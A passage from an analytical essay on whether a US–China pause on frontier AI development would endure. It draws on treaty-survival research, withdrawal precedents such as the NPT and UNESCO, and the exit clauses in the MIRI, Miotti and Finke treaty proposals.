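These estimates deserve only modest weight. Alexander praises Kokotajlo's accuracy about AI from 2021 to 2025, but forecasting technology is different from forecasting how long governments will keep an agreement. Of the precedents Alexander cites, the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. An estimate close to 50% may reflect little more than uncertainty about which of these an AI deal would resemble. Still, people promoting a plan are normally tempted to overstate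 its chances, and an estimate near 50% shows little sign of that.

*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also predicts that Plan S, the nearly complete halt, would collapse for "all the usual reasons". This prediction is an important step in the argument for Plan A, and it needs more support. If the usual reasons are elections, lobbying and fear of a rival, they apply to Plan A as well. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario conceded that Plan S might be the better plan.

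### Would political support last?

Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China can both fear AI without having a bargain that both want to keep. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but Washington would find these concessions the hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

Alexander argues that China would agree because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. That explains why China would sign, but not why a later American president would stay. A partial answer, which neither of them gives, is that once China had the research, the United States could not take it back by leaving, so the most painful concession would no longer be a reason to leave. A president who wanted to leave would have to believe that the United States could win a new race from a roughly equal start.

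Friedman also thinks Plan A exaggerates what a president can do. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' claims, none of which changes when a president wins an election. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions, notice periods, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. This might last longer, but it would restrain less at first, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years do not think there is time for it.

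In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht doubts that even the present interest in a pause will last. He wrote it before Plan A appeared, about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction. The idea appeals to populists on the left and right, whose concerns include jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. Leicht argues that such alliances can block legislation but rarely pass any, and that moderates will condemn the pause to show that they are not against growth.

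If the alliance did win, he expects it to pass the easy domestic part before the presidential primaries and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and the race would resume there. Most of this is about whether a pause would be adopted, but it also bears on how long one would last. Supporters who want different things can be bought off one group at a time, for example with payments to displaced workers. But the 60-vote hurdle that makes a pause hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal.

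Kokotajlo disagrees with Leicht about the order of events. According to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Gan's model partly supports this view, since the follower slows down when the leader stops, but it still catches up after 12 months. If that is right, the United States would have about a year to turn its pause into a joint one, and Leicht doubts that a treaty could come quickly.

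Kokotajlo compares the deal to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than to a treaty that both sides sign and then leave to run. Close contact might help governments settle disputes before they became reasons to quit. But the wartime alliance held while the two countries had a common enemy and fell apart soon after they won. A successful pause would have the same problem if people stopped believing in the danger.

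Kokotajlo's remedy for a broken deal is to destroy the data centres built under it. Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres might themselves cause a crisis, since each side would be tempted to use, seize or destroy them before the other did. Gan's simulations suggest that a pause could be worthwhile even if a faster race followed. In them, a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, although computing power grows throughout. This result assumes that the first country to finish the race removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

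The most ambitious reply to the sceptics is that voters would prosper under the pause and so would not want to end it. In Alexander's account, growth from the AI that Plan A permits funds a yearly dividend for every American of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Trusted AI forecasters in this scenario also help persuade the public that the policy is working.

If anything like this happened, it would remove much of the ordinary economic case for repeal. But the dividend would give voters a stake in AI rather than in the limits on it, and a candidate could promise to raise the ceiling and pay a larger dividend. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are also still in paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of that time to be unrecognisable, so it is very hard to say whether they would defend a deal from 2029 or blame it for what had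 happened to them.

MIRI's proposal, which predates Friedman's and Leicht's criticisms, offers a more modest answer to the problem of public support. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so voters would lose little that they already had. Voters would still forgo any benefits that better AI might have brought them, and these would add up over a halt that could last for decades.

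A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested, as a compromise, heavily restricting the supply of computing power while letting algorithms improve, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. This would address the problem that Gan identifies, because a secret restart late in the pause would have little more computing power than one at the beginning. It would also mean giving up many of the data centres that produce Plan A's enormous dividends, so this version of the pause might be the hardest to defend at an election, even though it would be the easiest to police.

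## How long treaties, laws and executive orders survive

The forecast for Plan A implies about a 6.3% risk each year that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired. By comparison, only about 1.2% of the nearly 8,000 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 ended in an average year. But most of those agreements required much less of a government than AI restraint would, so their low rate of ending is limited evidence that an AI deal would last.

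### Treaties and executive agreements

The count comes from Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, who followed 7,966 agreements through the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. When an agreement disappeared from the list, Nyarko treated it as having ended, and 20% of them did. The data cover 129,518 agreement-years (one agreement observed for one year), so the average annual hazard is

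(0.20 × 7,966) / 129,518 ≈ 1.2%

Only 5% of these agreements were Senate-approved treaties. The rest were executive agreements. To compare the two forms, Nyarko used a Cox model, a kind of survival analysis, which is most common in medical research. It gives agreement i, at age t, the hazard

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × e^(βx_i)

Here h_0 is the baseline risk at that age, x_i describes the agreement (its legal form, subject and so on), and β measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk. For treaties, Nyarko estimates β at −1.17 when the president had strong support in the Senate and −1.32 when support was weak. Since e^(−1.17) is 0.31 and e^(−1.32) is 0.27, a treaty's yearly risk is less than a third of that of a comparable executive agreement. The difference remains after Nyarko controls for the subject, the partner country and the president who signed.

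The model's "typical" agreement is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Its chance of ending within the study period of about thirty years was 14% if it was a treaty and 40% if it was an executive agreement, equivalent to annual hazards of about 0.5% and 1.7%. Nyarko also gives 15% and 50%, but these appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the yearly risks and so overstate the chance of ending. An AI treaty with the same hazard as the typical treaty would have a 95% chance of lasting Plan A's eleven years and an 86% chance of lasting thirty.

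AI agreements may well be atypical. The United States uses treaties for 94% of its extradition agreements but only 1% of its defence agreements, so the estimate for defence depends heavily on assuming that the treaty form helps as much there as elsewhere.

It is also unclear why treaties last longer. The law can't explain much of the difference, because a president can usually withdraw from either kind of agreement unilaterally. Nyarko argues that presidents seek Senate approval only for promises they take seriously, because it is so hard to get. If so, treaties should have a bigger advantage when the president has little support in the Senate, since approval is hardest to get then. They do, but the difference is small (a 73% reduction in the yearly risk of ending, compared with 69%), and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

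On this explanation, treaties last because of the commitment that existed before anyone signed them. A president who rushed an AI treaty through the Senate in the weeks after a disaster would have a treaty, but perhaps not the settled support that usually comes with one.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko's method counts planned endings as failures. Many executive agreements expire because the parties wanted them to. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan cooperated on the export of surplus American farm produce through four successive short-lived agreements, changing the goods and quantities each time. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term.

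So planned expiry probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.5% and 1.7%, though measuring how much would require coding the intended duration of thousands of agreements. The objection also suggests that an AI deal could have a fixed term. Koremenos describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A fixed term let both sides accept quotas that neither would have accepted permanently. Later agreements changed the quota shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

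China might likewise accept a cap for five years that it would never accept for thirty. An AI agreement that governments renewed twice, for five years each time, would outlast Plan A. But at each renewal date, a government could leave without breaking any promise, and a president who wanted to race would only have to let the agreement expire.

### Leaving while others stay

When one country leaves a treaty with many members, the treaty usually continues without it. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* collects every unilateral exit from a multilateral treaty in the United Nations' treaty records from 1945 to 2010. States ratified 2,579 of these treaties a total of 74,255 times and left only 572 times. Calculating an annual exit rate would require knowing how long each ratification was in force. But even if the average were only ten years, which is surely too low, the rate would be less than 0.08%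 a year.

States were particularly unlikely to leave security treaties. Schmidt identifies 222 "initial" exits, in which a state did not follow another out of the same treaty. Nine of these were from the 244 security treaties, and 121 were from the 1,049 economic treaties. An AI agreement would have features of both types.

Schmidt mainly examines what a country loses by leaving a treaty. The study matches members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it, then compares how often each group joins other treaties to which the leaver already belongs. Over the seven years after an exit, members join 7.9% fewer of these treaties than they otherwise would. For a treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty barely change their behavior. The effect is larger for prominent exits, and exits from security and economic treaties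 also damage cooperation on other subjects.

Schmidt's detailed example is France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's status of forces agreement, which governs how members treat one another's troops on their soil. The other members already knew what France intended, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

This is some of the best evidence that reversing a commitment brings a penalty, but it is not encouraging for AI. A loss of 29 ratifications spread over 25 countries and seven years is small compared with a lead in the most valuable technology in the world. The constructed example earlier also suggested that a penalty must grow with the temptation to leave if the forgone gains keep rising, and this one doesn't. However, the estimate averages over many exits that hardly anyone noticed, and Schmidt leaves out two-country treaties because the records rarely show which side ended them.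 If the United States left a deal with China, the main penalty would be that China resumed racing too.

Withdrawals from international organisations show a similar pattern. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 488 exits since 1914 from a set of 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 amount to three or four a year worldwide. The annual hazard of withdrawal is this rate divided by the number of memberships in force. With an illustrative average of 3,000 memberships, it would be about 0.1%.

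Countries tend to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when their power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that a declining country has a reason to force a renegotiation before its position gets worse, while a rising country can wait. If a pause let China catch up, the United States would be the declining side, and by this reasoning it would be more likely than China to threaten to leave.

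By some counts, governments never carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. These figures include that case as a membership that survived. An AI treaty could survive in the same way if one member threatened to leave and the others raised the training cap to keep it in, but the treaty would then restrain training much less.

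About half the countries that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026. Such gaps do UNESCO limited harm, but a two-year gap in a cap on AI training would be much worse, because companies could use it to build the systems the cap was meant to prevent. The knowledge of how to build them would remain after the country rejoined.

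Researchers disagree about whether nationalism drives withdrawals from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no consistent link and note that many nationalist governments never withdraw. Choi (2022) finds that nationalism is an important cause. If Choi is right, the recent strength of nationalist parties is a reason to expect a higher withdrawal rate in the coming decades than the historical average. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, although only a handful were formal intergovernmental organisations.

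An international organisation usually survives when a member leaves. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and finds that the average withdrawal did not raise the risk of dissolution, but the withdrawal of a founding member did. The withdrawal of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the member came back. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, would be both founders and the most powerful members of an AI agreement, so the last two findings point in opposite directions. Neither helps much, because the other members could not maintain a pause if either country resumed racing to develop AI.

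### When leaders change

Only some of the research on leaders covers promises that cost money every year, such as joint military operations. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) found that a country was more likely to leave these operations early after a change of leader. An example from after the period studied is Spain's withdrawal from Iraq. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero had campaigned on bringing home the 1,300 Spanish soldiers there, and he did so within two months of winning the 2004 election.

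Pilster and colleagues give three reasons why a new leader might behave differently. The new leader may never have wanted the operation. A leader who started it may discount evidence that it is failing, whereas a successor has no past decision to defend. And the groups that supported the old leader on condition that the operation continued may have no influence over the new one. All three reasons could apply to an AI pause. Having no past decision to defend would make it easier for a successor to end a pause, whether it had stopped working or was still needed.

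Leader changes are not random. Voters may remove a government because they dislike the operation, in which case the new leader only carries out what public opinion had already made likely. To reduce this problem, Pilster and colleagues use matching, which compares otherwise similar cases with and without a new leader.

Alliances look sturdier, at least among democracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied two-country alliances from 1919 to 1989 and, according to Pilster and colleagues, found no sign that new leaders made democracies more likely to break their promises, even when those leaders had different groups of supporters. In non-democracies, a change in the groups that keep the government in power did raise the risk. However, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that regular turnover makes democracies less reliable allies.

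Members of an alliance give up little in most years, because they have to fight only if war comes. Countries that restrained AI would give up something every year, as countries in a military operation do, so the results on coalitions are probably the better guide to how an American election could affect a deal. For China, the alliance study suggests that the leader's supporters matter as well as the leader. A successor to Xi Jinping who relied on the same parts of the Communist Party might be more likely to keep the deal than one who owed power to the armed forces or the technology industry.

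Elections can also affect commitments when the incumbent stays in office. Tago (2009) studied the coalition in Iraq between 2003 and 2006 and found no clear effect of leadership change itself, but countries were more likely to withdraw in months when they held elections. A government that wants to stay in office can adopt its opponents' popular promise before they can carry it out.

### Executive orders, programmes and statutes

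*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) found that presidents are more likely to revoke an executive order when they are ideologically distant from the president who issued it. President Biden's order on AI safety, which lasted less than fifteen months, fits this pattern.

Much of the risk to an executive order falls on the few known dates when a new president may take office, so a single annual rate of revocation would describe it badly. The White House changed party after five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. Suppose that an order restraining AI, issued in 2029, would survive a handover within the same party but not one between parties. To last until 2040, it would have to get through January 2033 and January 2037 without a change of party. If the risk of a change were five in seven each time, the order's chance of lasting would be (2/7)², or about 8%. At even odds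 each time, it would be 25%. Seven elections are too few for a reliable rate, and a president from the other party might keep the order. Even so, an executive order looks like a very poor way to secure an eleven-year commitment unless both parties support it.

Raw revocation rates for executive orders would also be hard to compare with the treaty figures, because presidents often revoke an order to replace it with an updated version. Such a replacement is more like the successive farm-export agreements with Taiwan than a reversal.

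Federal programmes are vulnerable to a change of party even though they are protected by statute and usually by the people who benefit from them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards and found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme when its own partisan make-up differed more from that of the Congress that created the programme. An AI cap would have fewer beneficiaries to defend it than most spending programmes. Congress could also keep the cap in law but cut the inspectors' budget.

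Outright repeal is harder. *Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2020), a history of repeals since the nineteenth century, finds that repeals are most likely when a united party wins control after a long time in the minority. Republicans won both houses and the presidency in 2016 after years of promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but were too divided to do it. They instead reduced the penalty for not having insurance to zero. The act would not appear in a count of repealed laws, although one of its central provisions no longer had any force.

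### Comparing the rates

| Commitment | Annual hazard | Chance of lasting 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a multilateral treaty (Schmidt; assumes ten years in force on average) | Below 0.08% | Above 99% |
| Typical Senate-approved treaty (Nyarko) | 0.5% | 95% |
| All US agreements, 1982–2012 (Nyarko) | 1.2% | 87% |
| Typical US executive agreement (Nyarko) | 1.7% | 83% |
| Plan A, as forecast | 6.3% | 49% |

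The rows measure different events. Schmidt counts open decisions by one country to leave, which is close to reversal as defined here. Nyarko counts every agreement that dropped off the list, including those that expired on schedule or were replaced, so the rate is higher. The Plan A forecast includes serious impairment, which the other two would not count if the agreement remained in force. The table omits statutes and military coalitions because the findings on them show what raises the risk but do not give a yearly rate for a comparable promise.

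Even so, the forecast hazard for Plan A is more than twelve times that of a typical treaty. Either the forecasters are far too pessimistic, or AI restraint is a very different kind of commitment from those in most treaties.

### Easy promises in strong forms

The second explanation is more plausible, because governments choose which promises to make and how to make them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that countries keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Koremenos makes a similar point about permanence. The United States has ratified human rights treaties of unlimited duration that require little change in its behaviour, whereas the coffee agreements lasted only a few years each but required it to help run a cartel, against its own free-market principles. The coffee treaty was arguably a deeper commitment than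 the convention against racial discrimination, although only the convention is still on the State Department's list.

A small number of costly treaties can disappear inside an average. Suppose that 95 of every 100 treaties ask for almost nothing and have an annual hazard of 0.3%, while the other five are expensive to keep and have a hazard of 5%. The average is

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.5%

which matches the figure for a typical Senate-approved treaty. Yet after ten years about 40% of the costly treaties would have ended, compared with 3% of the easy ones. The invented 5% could be wrong in either direction, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

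A president can get 67 senators to approve a treaty only if both parties can live with it, and such a promise would probably last in any legal form. Nyarko's controls for subject and partner country remove some of this selection effect, but two agreements on the same subject with the same country can still differ greatly in how burdensome they are and who objects to them. Putting a bitterly contested AI deal into a treaty would therefore not bring its hazard down to 0.5%. But if a deal did win 67 votes, it would be less contested than most people now expect.

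Selection could also make the figures understate how much the treaty form helps. Governments sometimes ask for a strong legal form because they expect the other side to be tempted to break its promise. If they did this often, treaties would include more than their share of difficult promises. The extradition treaties show little sign of this. Nyarko thinks presidents probably use the treaty form for extradition because they doubt that courts would let them hand over a suspect under a weaker kind of agreement.

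A better comparison would include only agreements that required governments to give up something valuable, and would measure how long governments actually observed them. Too few such agreements exist to fit a survival model, especially ones that limit a technology with large military and commercial value.

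## Duration, exit clauses and the cost of leaving in treaty texts

Most treaties have an exit clause, which sets out how members may lawfully leave. It usually includes a notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the treaty. The text cannot stop a determined government from ignoring these terms and leaving, but it does affect how long a lawful exit takes and whether other countries accept that the government has left.

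### Treaties without an exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets default rules for leaving treaties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way a treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

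It is unclear which treaties without an exit clause imply a right to withdraw. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) traces the vague wording of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to a disagreement among the lawyers who prepared it. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, thought that states could leave military alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, but not disarmament treaties. An AI treaty might count as either technical cooperation or disarmament, so omitting an exit clause would not reliably prevent states from leaving.

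Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must be unforeseen, remove an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators would worry about outsiders from the start, so members would find it hard to claim later that the problem was unforeseen. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is usable in practice.

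### What treaties usually contain

Governments seldom rely on these defaults. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a random sample of 234 agreements. Some of these agreements also had escape clauses, which let a state suspend some duties for a time without leaving and appeared in 19% of the sample. Only about 6% had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date.

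Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 142 agreements and found exit clauses in 60%. According to Helfer, nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The usual notice period is six or twelve months. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties where each member is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Where the problem is time inconsistency, treaties more often have a waiting period, an initial set of years in which no member may leave. AI restraint has both problems, so an AI treaty that followed this pattern would have both provisions, but none of the AI proposals discussed below includes a waiting period.

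Many treaties also have a fixed term. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that fixed terms are more common where the future is harder to predict, as it is with AI. They may also shorten negotiations. Talks over agreements without a fixed term lasted twice as long, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). Faster talks would matter if governments were trying to agree on a pause in the months after an AI disaster.

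### Why negotiators allow exit

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments are more willing to join a treaty, and to accept demanding terms, if they can leave when it goes badly. But easy exit tempts them to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient, and members who expect others to leave have less reason to invest in complying. For example, China would be unlikely to dismantle data centres under a treaty that it expected the next American president to leave. In a model by Richardson and Stähler (2017), some levels of cooperation are high or low enough to remove all possibility of exit, and the best agreement never demands them.

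*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyses a similar trade-off for escape clauses. Governments signing a trade agreement cannot know how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. In the model, a government under unusual pressure can break the rules for a while, accept a penalty and then go back to cooperating. A government that suffers a severe shock will abandon the agreement if the penalty is too high, and governments will use the clause all the time if it is too low.

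An escape clause seems hard to apply to a cap on AI training. Under the trade rules Rosendorff and Milner discuss, a country that protects an industry must compensate the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation. The equivalent retaliation for a forbidden training run would be another forbidden training run, and neither country could then return to its earlier position. An escape clause might suit duties that are easier to resume, such as a pause on data centre construction. A country in recession could restart construction for a year while the training cap stayed in force.

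Strict exit terms do not always deter governments from signing a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. One explanation is that long notice protects each member from others leaving suddenly. States also preferred the types of exit clause they had signed before, which is a reason to use familiar wording in an AI treaty.

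The United States would want to bind China to an AI treaty while staying free to leave it. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, find the same dilemma in about 2,500 investment treaties. Capital-exporting democracies agree to longer commitments when their partners are less democratic. This suggests that the United States might accept stricter exit terms with China than it would with the United Kingdom. However, an investment treaty mainly restrains the country receiving the investment, while an AI treaty would restrain the United States at least as much as China.

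### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, is the best-known source of the wording in AI drafts. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause. The member must describe the events and give three months' notice (not six, as Finke states) to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody else has to agree that the events were extraordinary.

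The United States and the Soviet Union originally proposed an unlimited duration for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to renounce them permanently. As a compromise, the treaty was given an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of members could make this decision for all of them. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that included new disarmament principles and stronger reviews.

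A fixed first term can help a treaty start without making it expire later. But the NPT's procedure favoured continuation, because the text had the conference choose between extensions and did not mention letting the treaty lapse. The United States would probably not let a majority of other countries decide how long it must restrain its own AI companies. It could more easily accept a majority decision under the NPT, which let it keep its nuclear weapons.

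North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it had only one day of notice left. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many members do not accept the withdrawal as lawful, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.

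The treaty's record is less impressive than one departure among about 190 members suggests, because most members had no serious plans to build nuclear weapons and North Korea, which left, was one of the few that did. In an AI treaty, both the United States and China would have something to gain by leaving. The drafters could at least close the gap that North Korea used by requiring a government that suspends its notice of withdrawal to restart the full notice period.

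The NPT also has no provisions for punishing a member, whereas the coffee agreements of the same decade set out punishments in great detail. Koremenos (2014) argues that drafters may deliberately omit such provisions even when they matter. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, so the consequences of leaving were worse than the treaty's text suggested.

### Exit terms in the AI proposals

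Three proposals for limiting AI have exit terms detailed enough to compare. The earliest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). MIRI's terms are in *Article XV*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Finke recommends terms without drafting a full treaty. All three would let a state leave because of extraordinary events.

| Proposal | Duration | Notice | What a departing state must do |
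|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No end date; an agency may lift the cap if it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy superintelligence safely | 6 months | Describe the extraordinary events |
| MIRI | Unlimited | 12 months | Give up or disable its large AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under inspection |
| Finke | 5 years, by which time members should agree on conditions for relaxing the limits; otherwise they may extend by 2 years or terminate | 4 months | Nothing specified beyond the notice |

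Finke reviewed the main arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty because it has succeeded. Their exit clauses mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. An AI pause that ends when development becomes safe would therefore need a kind of clause with little precedent.

Finke doubts that anyone could write good criteria today for relaxing the limits, and would have a new organisation propose them during the first five years. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, in which governments agreed mainly to do research and left binding limits to a protocol two years later. Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the criteria for relaxing them. Those criteria would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects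 on society.

The agreement's weak point is its fifth year. If members could not agree on conditions, any one of them could also refuse an extension, and the agreement would end without anyone having to withdraw. Finke suggests that the consent of only some members might be enough, but the United States and China would surely be among them. An agreement that began in 2029 would face this decision in 2034, and a two-year extension would carry it only to 2036, early in Plan A's strict pause. Finke's own warnings about fixed terms also apply to the fifth year: companies that expect the term to end will prepare for it, and the renewal date gives lobbyists something to organise around.

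Under Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty, a departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. After it leaves, the remaining members may still take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions could include military force.

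A state that leaves because it dislikes the inspections might accept these terms, but one that leaves to build superintelligence would not hand over the chips it needs. Refusing would breach the treaty, and other members could dispute its exit as they dispute North Korea's. Article XV therefore keeps a formal right to withdraw but denies members the main thing they might want to withdraw for. Its effect on the United States or China would depend on whether anyone was prepared to enforce it against a nuclear power, and it would make both countries more reluctant to sign. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer 2010) finds that agreements among many countries are more likely to have low exit costs than agreements between two, so a worldwide treaty with terms this strict would be unusual.

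### Four months or longer

Finke bases a four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be free to respond before that country catches up. Finke uses the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, about four months, rather than the twelve months planned for the fastest one at gigawatt scale. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

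Suppose construction takes B months and the members notice it D months after it starts. If they immediately give notice of N months, they are free to train in month D + N. The outsider can begin training in month B, so the members start no later than the outsider if

N ≤ B − D

Finke's answer follows if construction takes four months and the members detect it immediately. If they took a month to detect it, the notice period could be no longer than three months. With the same one-month delay but twelve months of construction, the notice period could be up to eleven months.

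D could be negative. An AI treaty would probably track the sale of advanced chips, and an outsider would have to order tens of thousands of them. If the members learned of the order six months before a four-month construction project began, they could accept ten months' notice. Finke acknowledges that the recommendation assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a build-up.

An outsider of this kind would threaten all the members, so they would have reason to act together, either to raise the cap or to stop the outsider. An individual right to leave matters only if the members disagree about the threat. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

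The more likely problem is a member that wants to race. If the United States gave notice, China could do the same the next day, and both would be free to race at almost the same time, however long the notice period. Longer notice would still delay the race and leave more time for bargaining. Even four months' open warning is better than discovering a secret restart, because Gan's response window begins only after the rival has started training.

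The American electoral calendar favours a much longer period. Suppose a president who took office in January 2033 gave notice on the first day.

| Notice period | Withdrawal takes effect | Next national election |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2033 | 18 months later |
| 12 months | January 2034 | 10 months later |
| 24 months | January 2035 | Midterms already held |
| 48 months | January 2037 | Presidential election already held |

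Neither Finke's notice period nor MIRI's would give voters a chance to react before a withdrawal took effect. The Paris climate agreement gave American voters that chance in 2020, because its waiting period and notice period together delayed the country's exit until the day after the presidential election. Two years' notice would match the delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed for changes to economic rules.

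The objection is that a government facing a real emergency would not wait two years. Helfer warns that making exit too hard may lead to widespread violations if compliance unexpectedly becomes more burdensome. A treaty could meet both concerns with two notice periods: four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a dangerous facility, and two years in all other cases. A president who merely disliked the treaty would then have to give two years' notice.

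### Making it more expensive to leave

MIRI's certified shutdown would be easier to enforce if it did not depend on the departing government's cooperation. Finke mentions proposals in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. If a country left, its chips would stop working. Finke assumes that this technology will not be available, and a government planning to leave might first try to build chips without these locks. But if the locks worked, they would do more to restrain a departing country than any penalty written into the treaty.

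A treaty can also give members benefits that they would lose by leaving. Miotti's draft commits states to sharing the benefits of safe AI. Access to medical or scientific systems could matter a lot to a country that could not build its own. It would matter less to the United States, which would probably have built many of them. But these benefits would grow as AI became more useful, so the loss of them might keep pace with the gains a country forgoes by staying in the treaty.

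The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for trade penalties. It restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and no member has ever left. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be to refuse chips and chip-making machines to a country that withdrew. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments depend on American military protection and would hesitate to cut off the United States. China could more credibly threaten to restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025. The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, so it could threaten to cut off that access only if the deal had first allowed China to buy them.

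Huikuri and Shim describe investment treaties that a state can leave only during a set window and that renew automatically if it misses the window. An AI treaty could open its window in the third year of each US presidential term, so a new president would have to wait two years before giving notice. Members could also stagger the renewal dates, with the training cap up for renewal in one year and the inspections in another. Although this would give opponents more dates to organise around, no single deadline would put the whole treaty at risk.

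The other device is a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force after a country leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause protects existing investments for twenty years after withdrawal. An AI treaty could require a former member to keep admitting inspectors to any data centre built during its membership. Investors can take a government to arbitration if it ignores a survival clause, and an AI treaty would need someone with a similar power and the motive to use it.

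### Who can take the United States out

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court left the law unsettled by declining to decide the dispute over President Carter's termination of the Taiwan defence treaty. Four justices wanted the case dismissed because they thought it was a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Powell also favoured dismissal, but he thought a court could decide such a dispute once Congress as a whole had opposed the president, which it had not done.

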